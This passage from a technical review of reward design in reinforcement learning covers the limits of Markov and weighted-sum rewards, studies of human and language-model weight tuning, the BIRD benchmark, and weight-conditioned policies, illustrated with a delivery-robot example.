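Chebyshev scalarisation did little better than the weighted sum in Deep Sea Treasure and worse in Four-Room, even though it can in principle select outcomes in a concave part of the front. Both methods also found solutions during training and then lost them. The Four-Room counts are less certain, since Shah and Jeewa's discussion gives 14 and 11 where their table gives 12 and 9. On either count, most of the 64 settings duplicated a solution or failed to find one. Pareto Q-learning did best where it ran, but it could not run on Four-Room because it stores values for every combination of state and action, and Four-Room has too many. The experiment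 supports the geometric argument in a case built to show it, but is weaker evidence of how often concave fronts occur in practice.

### Looking beyond weighted sums to any reward

So far, the designer has fixed the terms and looked for weights. But a reward with different terms might produce the wanted behaviour. Theorists usually study this question for Markov rewards, the kind used in standard reinforcement learning. These depend only on the current step (the state, the action and sometimes the next state).

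*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers three ways to say what an agent should do. A designer can give a set of acceptable policies, all of which should be optimal while every other policy is worse. The designer can also rank policies, for instance as great, good or unacceptable, and need not compare every pair. A third option is to rank individual runs, as in "reach the goal safely in under thirty steps, or at least reach the halfway point in under twenty". For each option, Abel and colleagues found tasks that no Markov reward can express.

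One of their examples is an agent on a grid that must always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. A delivery robot has a similar task if it can keep to either side of the corridors but must always use the same side, so that people know where to walk. Suppose it passes through two corridors, and in the second it earns c for keeping left and d for keeping right. Keeping left in both must earn more than switching from left to right, so c must be larger than d. Keeping right in both must earn more than switching from right to left, so d must be larger than c. No reward satisfies both conditions, because what the robot earns in the second corridor can't depend on what it did in the first.

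Another of their counterexamples, which matters less in practice, is a pair of policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches. Both policies always earn the same return, so no reward can make one better than the other.

To see how common such tasks are, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly all the conditions they tried, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. Because the sets were random, people's actual goals may be easier or harder to express.

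Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that either constructs a suitable reward or reports that none exists. It computes how often each state is visited by each acceptable policy and by every policy that differs from an acceptable one by a single action. Requiring the acceptable policies to earn more then gives a list of linear inequalities in the unknown rewards, which standard software can solve quickly. The same approach can check weights if the terms are fixed, because the weights are then the unknowns. For Moderate, the inequalities are w > 2 and w < 1, which no weight satisfies.

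Abel and colleagues tested the algorithm on a textbook grid with a goal, a fire and a slippery floor that sends 35% of moves sideways. The acceptable policies were extremely cautious near the fire. The usual reward, +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, made slightly different policies optimal, while the reward the algorithm constructed led the agent to an acceptable one. However, the algorithm needs a complete model of the environment. They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both.

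### What preferences must be like to fit a reward

Bowling and colleagues approach the reward hypothesis from the other side, by asking which preferences a Markov reward can express. They start from a designer's preferences between gambles, where a gamble gives each possible history of events some probability. A suitable reward exists if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms:

- Completeness: for any two gambles, the designer prefers one or is indifferent between them.
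- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if A is at least as good as B, then a coin flip between A and C is at least as good as the same flip between B and C, and the reverse also holds.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step in front of two futures multiplies the difference in value between them by a fixed factor from 0 to 1.

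The first four are the axioms of expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s. They guarantee that some number u measures how good each history is. The fifth allows u to break up into rewards. If t is the first step and h is the rest of the history, then

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

Here the discount γ can differ from step to step. The corridor task violates the fifth axiom because the preceding step can reverse a preference. Keeping left in the second corridor is better after going left and worse after going right, but multiplying a difference by γ, a number from 0 to 1, never reverses it.

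A limit on averages violates independence. Suppose the designer wants as many parcels as possible with at most 2 bumps an hour on average. The half-and-half mix, with 7 parcels and 2 bumps, is then better than Careful. Now suppose the robot flips another coin, working as Fast on heads and keeping to the original option on tails. Combined with the mix, this gives 8.5 parcels and 3 bumps, which breaks the limit. Combined with Careful, it gives 7 parcels and 2 bumps, which is acceptable. The version with Careful is now better, although both options were changed in the same way. Bowling and colleagues construct a similar example and another in which a limit violates continuity.

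Whether such cases count against the reward hypothesis depends on whether the axioms are requirements of rationality. A defender of the hypothesis can say that a goal that violates independence is incoherent. But limits on averages are common in engineering and regulation, and the people who set them seldom feel confused about what they want. Completeness is also open to doubt, since a person may have no view on how much mercy makes up for a given loss of justice. Bowling and colleagues' theorem identifies what anyone who accepts the hypothesis must also accept, but they take no position on whether the hypothesis is true.

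### Worst cases, risk and keeping options open

The axioms are hard to apply to a particular design. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives more direct tests for three kinds of goal. The tests require the reward to rank all policies correctly, not just to put the right policy at the top. A Markov reward can make any single deterministic stationary policy optimal, but training on a complex task rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to correctly rank the imperfect policies that training might produce.

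Their first result concerns goals that depend only on the expected returns of several reward terms. If any Markov reward ranks policies as such a goal does, a weighted sum of those terms does too. So if no weights work, no other Markov reward will work either, unless the designer changes what the agent can observe or what the goal depends on. The economist John Harsanyi proved a similar result in 1955, that under certain conditions a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

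Suppose the robot serves two hospital wards, and the designer cares about whichever ward gets fewer parcels on average. Sending all six parcels to one ward scores 0, and sending three to each scores 3. Under a weighted sum, the even split scores halfway between sending everything to the first ward and sending everything to the second, so it can tie with those policies but never beat both. Skalse and Abate prove that a reward can express this goal only if one term is never larger than any of the others, for example because one ward always gets the fewest parcels whatever the robot does. They reach similar conclusions about strict priorities and about maximising one term once another has reached a threshold.

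Risk aversion is a problem even with a single reward term. Many people would take a certain return of 5 over an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists model this with a utility function that grows more slowly as the total rises, such as the square root. Skalse and Abate prove that if the discount factor is at least 0.5 and two Markov rewards rank all conceivable runs in the same order, then one return is the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus a constant. So no Markov reward can produce a return equal to the square root of the original return across all those runs. A designer can still square the force of each impact inside a reward term, because that depends on one event. This doesn't work for the square of the total force, because with two impacts x and y it is x² + 2xy + y², and 2xy depends on both. Some exceptions exist when the environment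 restricts which runs are possible, but using them requires detailed knowledge of the environment.

Skalse and Abate's third kind of goal is modal, meaning that it concerns what the agent could do as well as what it does. Their example is that the agent should always be able to return to its starting point. If a robot works in a building with a known floor plan, the designer can list the rooms it couldn't get back from, such as those behind one-way doors, and penalise entering them, but the list would be wrong in another building. Skalse and Abate prove that every modal goal has a matching Markov reward in each environment, but that no single reward works in all environments unless the goal doesn't really depend on the environment.

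### Is a single number enough?

These theorems bear on a wider dispute about intelligence. In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver and co-authors proposed that we can understand intelligence and all its associated abilities as serving to maximise reward. According to Skalse and Abate, *Scalar reward is not enough*, the reply by Peter Vamplew and co-authors, argues that multi-objective learning can capture important aspects of intelligence that a scalar reward cannot. The reply uses qualitative arguments and biological evidence to consider which approach is the better foundation for general intelligence, including how feasible and safe each is.

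The theorems support Vamplew's side on one point, that some preferences can't be expressed as a scalar Markov reward. They don't refute Silver's main proposal, because an agent could become highly intelligent by maximising some reward even if many human goals can't be expressed that way. Abel and colleagues leave this larger hypothesis to future work. The theorems apply directly to the narrower problem of someone building a delivery robot, who needs to know whether a reward can express one particular goal.

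Keeping several numbers can also be useful even when one would do. Hayes and colleagues imagine asking a robot why it broke a vase. If the robot uses a single value, it can report only that swerving would have scored 3.451 points lower. With separate values, it can report that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of hitting the family dog by 0.5%. Its owner can then check whether the estimate or the weighting was wrong. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that, for any set of deterministic policies, there are several Markov rewards that together characterise it. For the corridor task, a designer could count left turns separately in each corridor and require the two counts to match.

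A defender of scalar reward can reply that the counterexamples depend on an artificially limited description of the state. If the state includes which side the robot took in the first corridor, a reward of 1 for taking the same side in the second can produce the wanted behaviour. Bowling and colleagues accept this remedy for tasks of that type. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) likewise describes a ranking of policies that Markov rewards can't produce but reward machines can. A reward machine is a reward with a small memory that changes as events occur.

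The reply also works for limits that apply within a run. Suppose the robot's state includes the number of bumps so far this hour. The designer can drop the penalty for each bump and instead subtract 5 when the robot has its third bump of the hour. Fast then scores 5, Moderate 6 and Careful 4, so Moderate wins. The half-and-half mix scores 4.5. Whether a behaviour lies in a dent therefore depends on which terms the designer chooses. Memory also helps with risk, since an agent that tracks its total so far can receive the change in that total's square root at each step.

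Memory does not help with limits on averages over many runs. A complete record of the robot's hour doesn't show how often it would have bumped into people in the other hours it might have had. A reward that depends on the whole history still requires the first four axioms, including independence, which a limit on the average violates. For the same reason, no such reward can express the goal of helping the worse-off ward on average. Memory isn't enough for modal goals either, because the state must also include facts about the building, such as which doors lock behind the robot.

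Even when a richer state solves the problem, the designer has to know what to add to it. The robot needed a count of bumps for the bump limit and a record of one choice for the corridors. Adding the entire history would cover both and spare the designer the choice, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. Two choices at each of 20 corridors give more than a million histories. Abel and colleagues doubt that rewards over whole histories are a reasonable target for learning, and Bowling and colleagues note that an agent or observer with limited memory may be unable to compute them.

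## Searching for weights by hand and by machine

Even when suitable weights exist, the designer has to find them, usually by repeatedly training an agent, watching it and changing the weights. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 reinforcement-learning practitioners, and 92% of them had designed their latest reward by trial and error.

Each pass through the loop needs a new training run. A run takes 12 to 72 hours for the simulated arm in *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction*. A full run for the racing game Gran Turismo 7 takes about ten days on a high-end graphics chip and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles, according to Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*.

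The number of combinations also grows exponentially with the number of terms. Only n − 1 of the n weights are free choices, so trying m values for each takes mⁿ⁻¹ runs. With three values per weight, three terms take 9 runs and eight terms take 2,187, which would occupy one computer for three years at 12 hours a run. Designers therefore try a few settings and use their judgement to pick the next one.

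### An experiment with food and water

Booth and colleagues tested how well this works in Hungry Thirsty, a small simulated grid with food in one corner and water in another. A run lasts 200 steps. The agent is hungry at every step unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. At each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks. Its score on the task is the number of steps on which it isn't hungry. The best policy is to drink when thirsty and otherwise go to the food and eat.

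The reward is a weighted sum with four weights, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. Booth and colleagues chose each weight from nine values between −1 and 1 and dropped the combinations that obviously reward endless drinking, which left 5,196 reward functions. They trained ten agents on each one with Q-learning. Then they repeated the experiment with other discount factors and another learning rate, which controls how much each new experience changes the agent's estimates.

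They ranked the rewards by how many steps without hunger the agents collected over all of training. The rankings barely agreed from one setting to the next, so how well a reward worked depended on the setting. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.04 and 0.12. With one set of weights, agents averaged about 94,000 steps without hunger at γ = 0.8 but only about 13,000 at γ = 0.99.

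Changing the discount factor γ can change which policy a reward favours, so some of γ's effect may have little to do with learning. The learning rate doesn't change which policy a reward favours, yet the rankings at the two learning rates had a tau of only 0.11.

Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. Booth and colleagues compared four algorithms in pairs, using 107 expert-written rewards that favoured the right policy in easy layouts. In five of the six pairs, the two algorithms' rankings of the rewards were almost unrelated. One reward led to about 139,000 steps without hunger under one algorithm and about 15,000 under another. Rombach and colleagues similarly found that extra weight on syntax badly hurt the performance of one language model but not the other.

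Booth and colleagues call a reward overfitted if it works well in the setting where the designer chose it but does worse than some alternative across other settings. Overfitting can also distort research comparisons, making a new algorithm look worse than an old one only because someone tuned the reward for the old one.

### How experts chose their weights

Booth and colleagues then asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, more than half of them PhD students, to solve Hungry Thirsty. Each had an hour to choose the four weights, an algorithm and its settings. On average, each person tried 4.1 different rewards.

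To check the final rewards, the researchers calculated the best policy for each one directly, so any failures couldn't be due to poor training. The calculated policy was right for 25 of the 30 rewards when food and water were in adjacent corners, but for only 14 when they were in opposite corners. The participants knew that their reward had to work wherever the food and water were, so 16 of them, or 53%, had failed to encode the task.

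The 68% overfitting figure covers a smaller group, the 22 people who tried several rewards and ended with one that was correct at least in the easy layouts. Of these, 15 had earlier tried and abandoned a reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. This is a loose test of overfitting because it doesn't check whether the final reward did better in the designer's own setup, so some of the 15 may just have chosen badly.

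Booth and colleagues trace many of the incorrect rewards to a misunderstanding of what the numbers do. Most participants (83%) rated how good it was to be in each state, as if they were marking single moments. The agent maximises the total over the run, so a small reward that it can collect at every step may outweigh a large one that takes effort to reach. One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, that being hungry and thirsty was worst, and that avoiding thirst was better than avoiding hunger:

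| State | Points on the task | This participant's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | 1 | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, and the agent sets off after a drink. Thirst arrives after ten steps on average, but suppose this time it takes 15. The agent earns 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 on the way, about 6 while it eats, and about −9 on the walk back, for a total of −0.3. If it had spent those 24 steps drinking at the water, it could have earned up to 7.2. The best policy under this reward is to keep drinking and never eat.

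Only about 30% of the participants mentioned that rewards accumulate. One of them warned against a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, because the agent would stay at the water collecting it instead of looking for food. That participant's own reward function still gave 0.5 for this state, and it failed when the food and water were in opposite corners.

The participants could have avoided the problem by using the task's own points as the reward, since every available algorithm could learn from them, but 97% added other rewards or penalties. Booth and colleagues recommend writing the reward twice, once to define the task and once as a setting of the algorithm that the designer can adjust to speed up learning. However, Hungry Thirsty is one small environment with a known correct score, which many real tasks lack.

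### Scoring weights before training

The participant's mistake would have shown up in a comparison of total rewards for a few example runs, which is what the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measures. When some pairs are tied, its formula is

(P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)]

where P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank the same way, Q is the number they rank in opposite ways, X is the number tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only for the person.

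Suppose the delivery robot's designer prefers Careful to Moderate and Moderate to Fast. At w = 2, the three behaviours score 4, 2 and 2. The reward ranks two pairs in the designer's order and ties the third, so the coefficient is 2/√(3 × 2), or about 0.82. At w = 3, the scores are 4, 0 and −2, and the coefficient is 1. Careful scores highest at either weight, but only w = 3 also ranks Moderate above Fast, which helps if training stops short of the best policy. If the designer instead prefers Moderate to Careful and Careful to Fast, the coefficient never exceeds 0.33 at any w, which suggests that the reward's terms need to change.

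In the Lunar Lander study by Muslimani and colleagues, participants set the eight weights without training any agents. After each change, they immediately saw how the new weights scored the video clips. The average landing rate was 0.63 with the coefficient (standard error 0.18) and 0.20 without it (standard error 0.20). In the group of five without the coefficient, a standard error as large as the average means that nearly all the success came from one person's reward. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but one or two more successes in this smaller group would have changed the conclusion.

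The coefficient did little to shorten the search. People who had it adjusted their weights about 44 times, compared with about 50 for people without it, but they rated the work as 30% less demanding. Muslimani and colleagues had found a benefit on an easier task in 2025, when 11 practitioners chose between ready-made reward functions for Hungry Thirsty. Seeing the coefficient led to a 41% increase in how often they chose one that trained well. Because manual tuning was laborious, the group later used a smoothed version of the coefficient to fit weights to the clip preferences automatically.

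### A task where most weights work

The biomechanical simulations in *Demystifying Reward Design* suggest that tuning can be much easier. The researchers trained more than 500 policies for a simulated human arm. In one task, the arm had to press whichever of four buttons matched the colour on a display. The reward included a bonus for a correct press and a penalty for the fingertip's distance from the button. Some versions also penalised physical effort.

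Without the effort penalty, every bonus weight tested from 0.5 to 100 led to 100% success. At 0 or 0.25, the agent moved its finger to the button but usually failed to press it. The main drawback of very large weights was slower training, which took 12 million steps to settle with a weight of 8 and 24 million with a weight of 100.

The workable range was narrower in a second task, where the finger had to follow a moving target. The agent received the bonus at every step it spent inside the target. Weights from 0.125 to 1 worked well, but a weight of 8 made the agent less accurate. In the button task, effort weights above 10 prevented success under three of the four measures of effort.

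The researchers derived a short procedure from these results: start with a distance term and a bonus, adjust the bonus, and add an effort penalty only if the arm trembles. They tried it on a typing task, where the agent got under 10% of characters wrong after two million training steps. Earlier work had needed five million steps and a two-stage training programme to reach that level.

Much of the contrast with Hungry Thirsty comes from whether the terms compete. An agent that moves its finger to the right button earns more from the distance term and also gets closer to earning the bonus, so many different weights favour the same behaviour. In Hungry Thirsty, a reward for not being thirsty encourages the agent to stay at the water, away from the food. How often the agent receives a reward also matters. A single bonus for a button press can be made 200 times larger without changing the best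 policy, but a small reward at every step can add up to more than the reward for the task itself.

Booth and colleagues counted success over the whole of training and changed the algorithm, whereas the biomechanical study measured only the finished policies. It did not compare algorithms, so its wide ranges of weights don't show that the same weights would work with a different algorithm.

### Setting weights separately for each environment

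Tuning also gets harder when the same weights have to work in many places. Suppose the delivery robot behaves as the designer wants with any w from 0.5 to 1.5 on one floor of the building, and with any w from 1.2 to 3 on another. Only weights from 1.2 to 1.5 work on both floors, so the designer may repeatedly correct the robot's behavior on one floor and make it worse on the other.

Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, call the weights that work in an environment its feasible set. They found that people took less time to tune weights for environments with larger feasible sets. Their solution is to let the designer choose separate weights for each environment and have the robot infer a common set. If wᵢ stands for the designer's weights in environment i, the probability that w are the true weights is

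P(w | w₁, …, wₙ) ∝ P(w) × P(w₁ | w) × … × P(wₙ | w)

where P(w) is the probability before seeing the designer's choices. Each later factor is large if the behaviour that wᵢ produces in environment i scores well under w. Suppose the designer picks 0.6 on the first floor and 2.5 on the second. Neither works on the other floor, but values between 1.2 and 1.5 make the behaviour on both floors optimal, so the method favours them. The robot then plans with the average of the inferred weights.

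Ratner and colleagues tested this with 30 people on a grid-navigation task and 60 on a simulated robot arm that had to move around a person and a vase. Tuning weights separately for each environment took 51.4% less time on average than tuning one set for all of them. It also reduced regret in new environments by 69.8%, where regret is the amount by which the robot's true reward falls short of the best possible. In follow-up tests on a wider range of grids, the reductions were smaller, at 25.7% for time and 43.6% for regret.

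Much of the gain came from simpler subproblems. Separate tuning helped most when each environment contained three or four of the five relevant features, and made little difference when each contained two or all five. The participants had an easier job than most designers, because the researchers showed them the exact path the robot should take.

Weights that are easy to find may be less reliable in new environments. In the follow-up tests, larger feasible sets led to higher regret there. If almost any weights work during tuning, success does little to rule out the wrong ones. The wide ranges in the button-pressing task therefore help someone simulating that task, but they are little guide to which weights would suit a task where effort and accuracy compete.

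### Language models as weight tuners

A language model can take the designer's place in the loop. In *Self-correcting Reward Shaping via Language Models for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Games*, Afonso, Leite and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's o3 to set four weights in a racing game, for speed, leaving the road, position across the road and following the track. The goal, stated in words, was to drive as fast as possible without leaving the track.

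In each round, o3 received its earlier weights and a summary of the results, including how often the car finished a lap, left the road or ran out of time. It replied with new weights, and the researchers trained five agents on them. A human expert did the same job from the same kind of written summary. Neither o3 nor the expert saw any video.

| Round | Laps completed with o3's weights | Laps completed with the expert's weights |
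|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.4% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 73.6% | 13.6% |
| 2 | 62.0% | 66.0% |
| 3 | 72.4% | 86.8% |
| 4 | 76.8% | 93.6% |
| 5 | 80.4% | 26.0% |

The model reached a usable result much sooner than the expert, but the expert's best result was better. After round 1, the expert raised the penalty for leaving the road from 1 to 10, and the success rate rose from 13.6% to 66.0%. In the last round, the expert raised the penalty from 50 to 100. The success rate fell sharply, and the car ran out of time in 52% of attempts.

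The collapse may be partly due to chance. Results from the five agents trained on the last set of weights had a standard deviation of 43 percentage points. A designer who trains one agent per setting can't tell how much of a change in behaviour comes from the weights and how much from chance. The expert could also have gone back to the weights from round 4, so a search should keep the best setting, not just the latest. One expert and one game are too few to show whether people or models tune better in general.

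Other systems have a language model write the reward terms as well as the weights. Ma and colleagues start from a written description of the driving they want in Gran Turismo 7. The language model writes several candidate rewards, each a weighted sum, and the system trains agents only on the candidates with the highest Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A model that can interpret video then compares the trained agents in pairs and picks the best, and a person comments on it before the next round. To save time, the search uses training runs a fifth of the full length.

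This system produced agents competitive with GT Sophy, a champion-level racing agent with a reward that experts had refined by hand. But the coefficient here measures agreement with the video model's earlier choices rather than a person's, so if that model misjudges the driving, the filter will favour rewards that repeat the mistake.

### A benchmark for automated reward design

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) presents BIRD, a benchmark for systems of this kind. BIRD implements 14 published methods in one program, so researchers can change one part of a method without changing the rest. In most of the methods, a language model writes candidate rewards as code, a standard algorithm trains a policy on each, and the model revises the code based on the results.

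The researchers compared six of the methods on 21 simulated robot tasks. All but one method trained 40 policies per search, in five rounds of eight. REvolve did best on three of the four groups of tasks, and the others showed little consistent difference. Individual rewards varied much more in quality. In one round of Eureka, the model wrote eight rewards for pressing a button, and the resulting policies succeeded between 0% and 89% of the time.

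They also tested 30 design choices, such as how much history the model sees and how many candidates survive each round. Only four clearly helped:

- keeping the version of each policy that scored highest on its own reward during training
- ranking candidates by task success
- summarising the feedback for the model
- showing the model the last four turns of its work

Most of the other choices had small or unclear effects, including several of the researchers' own proposals. A search over combinations of simple choices worked better and produced two new methods that ranked first and second overall.

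Later rounds brought diminishing returns. The paper says this is probably because most of the rewards are weighted sums, and after the first round the model mainly tunes the coefficients and makes few large changes to the structure. This tuning can't add a necessary term that is missing. When the researchers gave Eureka 16 training runs per task, splitting them into several rounds made little difference on seven of ten tasks. On three harder tasks, a single round did worst, so feedback helped where the first attempts fell short.

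The search improved the policies but did not bring the rewards closer to the benchmark's own reward. On ten tasks with a robot arm, the researchers tested four methods and measured the distance between each method's reward and the benchmark's. Over five rounds, the distance fell significantly in only one of the 40 combinations of method and task, and rose in ten. This fits Booth and colleagues' finding that a reward can be good for training a particular agent without stating the task well.

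### High scores for unnatural behaviour

Two of the BIRD researchers also rated 257 video clips on whether the robot completed its task and whether it did so in the way they expected. In tasks where a simulated humanoid had to walk or crawl, nine of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The robots flailed their limbs as they moved. To check whether this was only a result of how the policies were trained, the researchers wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned about as much reward as the trained policies.

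In a care task, a robot arm learned to scratch a patient's itch and scored well on the benchmark. But at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain.

The search chose rewards by a score that left out part of what people wanted, so better tuning wouldn't have prevented these results. A model that judges the videos is an imperfect substitute. Its ratings differed from the benchmark scores by almost twice as much on the best policies as on weaker ones, so its feedback was least reliable where the search depended on it most. Contact force and speed are also hard for both people and models to judge from video.

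The rating study was small, and both raters had co-written the paper. They agreed less about naturalness than about whether a robot had completed its task. On the humanoid tasks, though, 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible, which left little room for disagreement. The paper predicts that stronger search methods will widen the gap between scores and natural behaviour unless naturalness becomes part of the objective or the feedback.

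## Seeing how behaviour changes with the weights

The number of possible weight settings grows so quickly with the number of reward terms that designers usually see the results of only a few. A weight-conditioned policy takes the weights as an input alongside the state, so after one long training run designers can try many more settings and watch the behaviour change without retraining.

### Training one policy for many weights

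Källström and Heintz (2019), in *Tunable Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulation using Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, describe a simple way to train such a policy:

1. Choose a lowest and a highest value for each weight.
2. At the start of each run, draw a set of weights at random from those ranges.
3. At each time step, give the policy the state and the weights, and let it choose an action.
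4. Calculate the reward with that run's weights, and store the experience together with the weights.
5. Update the policy regularly on a random batch of stored experience.

For the delivery robot, the designer could draw w from the range 0 to 3. The policy would learn to hurry when w is low and take care when it is high. Much of what it learns, such as how to steer round a corner, is useful at every weight. Ambadkar and colleagues point out that a single policy therefore needs less data and storage than a separate network for each setting.

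Källström and Heintz varied the reward weights in a small grid world, where an agent had to collect two items on opposite sides of a road with moving cars. It could cross the road or take a longer way round. With a penalty of 1 per time step, 20 per step on the road and 50 per collision, the agent took the long route, averaging 28.6 steps and almost no collisions. With a penalty of 10 for each of the three, the same agent went straight across in 14.2 steps and hit about two cars per run.

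### When the policy misrepresents the weights

When this policy receives certain weights, it may behave differently from a policy trained only on those weights. Källström and Heintz checked this by training separate agents on fixed weights. One setting had a penalty of 1 per time step and 50 per collision, but none for being on the road. The agent trained only on these weights spent 7.5 steps per run on the road. After the same amount of training, the weight-conditioned agent spent only 1.9, so a designer watching it would have wrongly concluded that these weights keep the agent off the road. With twice the training, the weight-conditioned agent spent 5.8 steps there.

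The separately trained agent isn't always the better guide to what a set of weights produces. With the three equal penalties of 10, it often took the long way round, because its training had settled on a poor policy. Its average results work out at about −235 points per run, against −123 for the weight-conditioned agent. When two agents behave differently under the same weights, the designer can score both with those weights, and the one with the higher score is closer to the best policy.

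The main risk is that the policy will perform poorly for weights that were rare in training. Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026), in *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, studied an extreme case, which involves algorithms that reuse old experience by replacing the weights stored with it. Suppose a one-legged robot is given equal weights on speed and energy use, shuffles forward briefly and falls over. The algorithm relabels this experience with weights that match the balance of speed and energy use the robot achieved. After many such runs, the stored weights cluster around the balances the robot happened to achieve.

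Bonin and colleagues tested relabelling with four algorithms on nine simulated control tasks. It made results worse in 19 of the 36 combinations and better in one. In those 19, the agents' weighted returns fell below 90% of the normal level for an average of 69% of all possible weights. Mixing one part replacement weights with three parts original weights cut that average to 6%.

Most designers who draw weights at random won't have such a severe problem. On a task that Bonin and colleagues examined closely, relabelling half of the experience did no measurable harm, and performance collapsed only when they relabelled all of it. In *Tunable Behaviours in Sequential Social Dilemmas using Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, O’Callaghan and Mannion (2021) also found that weight-conditioned agents can respond sensibly to some weights not used in training. Their agents were simulated predators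 that could hunt alone or together.

Sampling the weights evenly doesn't guarantee good behaviour for all of them, however, because some are harder to learn than others. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) proves that training for the best average over all weights can favour a policy that does badly in a hard region over one that does reasonably well for every weight.

One remedy is to concentrate training on the weights where the policy could improve most. Pathare, Laine and Haghir Chehreghani (2026), in *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles*, do this for a simulated truck. They find weights where the best policies so far tie, like w = 1.5 for Fast and Careful, and estimate how much a new policy could gain at each. Each run starts either with the most promising of these weights or with one from an earlier round,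 to keep the policy from forgetting what it has learned.

### Plotting the outcomes

Pathare and colleagues then tested their trained policy on 500 evenly spaced sets of weights, with five trips for each. They drew a Pareto plot with the cost of the driver's time on one axis and the cost of energy on the other. Each point is the average result for one set of weights, and the plot leaves out any set that another one dominates. A designer can see from the plot how much more energy a faster trip uses.

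On an empty road, the plot had a gap in the middle, which Pathare and colleagues attribute to the time limit. Slow trucks ran out of time before reaching their destination, so they all had nearly the same driver cost, and only those that used the least energy stayed on the front. A designer could mistake the gap for a concave region. A truck that never arrives can also look like a reasonable economy option on a plot of costs alone, so the researchers showed each policy's success rate as well.

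The comparison excludes every policy that had a collision, because an early crash ends the trip and makes its total penalty look low. Five trips are too few to establish that the remaining policies are safe, since a policy that crashes on one trip in ten has a 59% chance of completing five without a crash.

A Pareto plot also doesn't show how the agent achieves its results. *Objective-Behavior Alignment* (Mone, Osika and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a submarine that looks for treasure on both sides of its starting point. Two neighbouring points on the plot have almost the same treasure value and travel time, but the submarine goes left under one policy and right under the other. This matters if the waters on one side are off limits and nobody included that in the reward.

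Mone and colleagues look for neighbouring policies that get similar results but behave very differently, since these pairs are worth watching on video. They use a neural network to summarise each policy's movements as a point in a three-dimensional space, then compare how far apart neighbouring policies are in their results and in their behaviour. Among 160 policies for a simulated hopping robot, policy 50 lunged forward with large, abrupt movements, while its neighbour, policy 51, stayed more upright and moved smoothly. Overall measures of how well closeness in results matched closeness in behaviour were about 0.95 out of 1, so they would not have revealed this pair. The method doesn't show whether a difference matters, because that depends on what the robot is for.

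Plotting each outcome against one weight, with the others held fixed, is also useful. For the delivery robot, the graphs of bumps and parcels are flat except for a step down at w = 1.5. They show that changing w from 0.5 to 1.4 does nothing, while a small change near 1.5 has a large effect. A Pareto plot would show the same two outcomes but not the value of w at which the switch happens.

Some training methods smooth out this step. Bonin and colleagues describe an algorithm called CAPQL that adds a bonus for randomness so that results change gradually with the weights. Suppose the robot chooses Fast with probability p and otherwise Careful, and the designer adds such a bonus to its score:

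4 + (6 − 4w)p − p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

The best choice is p = 1/(1 + e^(4w − 6)). Average bumps then fall from 2.9 an hour at w = 1.25 to 2 at w = 1.5 and 1.1 at w = 1.75. With the bonus, the designer can choose 2 bumps an hour by setting the weight, as the graph suggests, but training on the plain weighted sum would bring back the jump.

These graphs can also expose poor training. Suppose A is the best policy at the current weights and B is the best after the designer raises the weight on term i by d. Let S be a policy's score at the old weights. Then

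S(A) ≥ S(B)

S(B) + d × Gᵢ(B) ≥ S(A) + d × Gᵢ(A)

Adding the two inequalities gives Gᵢ(B) ≥ Gᵢ(A). So if only one weight rises, the best policy's return on that term can't fall. If a graph of that return against the weight slopes downwards, the policy used at some of the weights is not the best one, or the designer averaged too few test runs.

de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, measured how closely returns follow their weights in three games. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if a return always rises with its weight and −1 if it always falls. In Tetris, the correlations for the three objectives were between 0.70 and 0.87. In a multiplayer battle game, the correlation for the "tower" reward was only 0.06. In Snake, the correlation for the "corpse" reward was −0.66, so giving it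 more weight generally led the agent to collect less of it.

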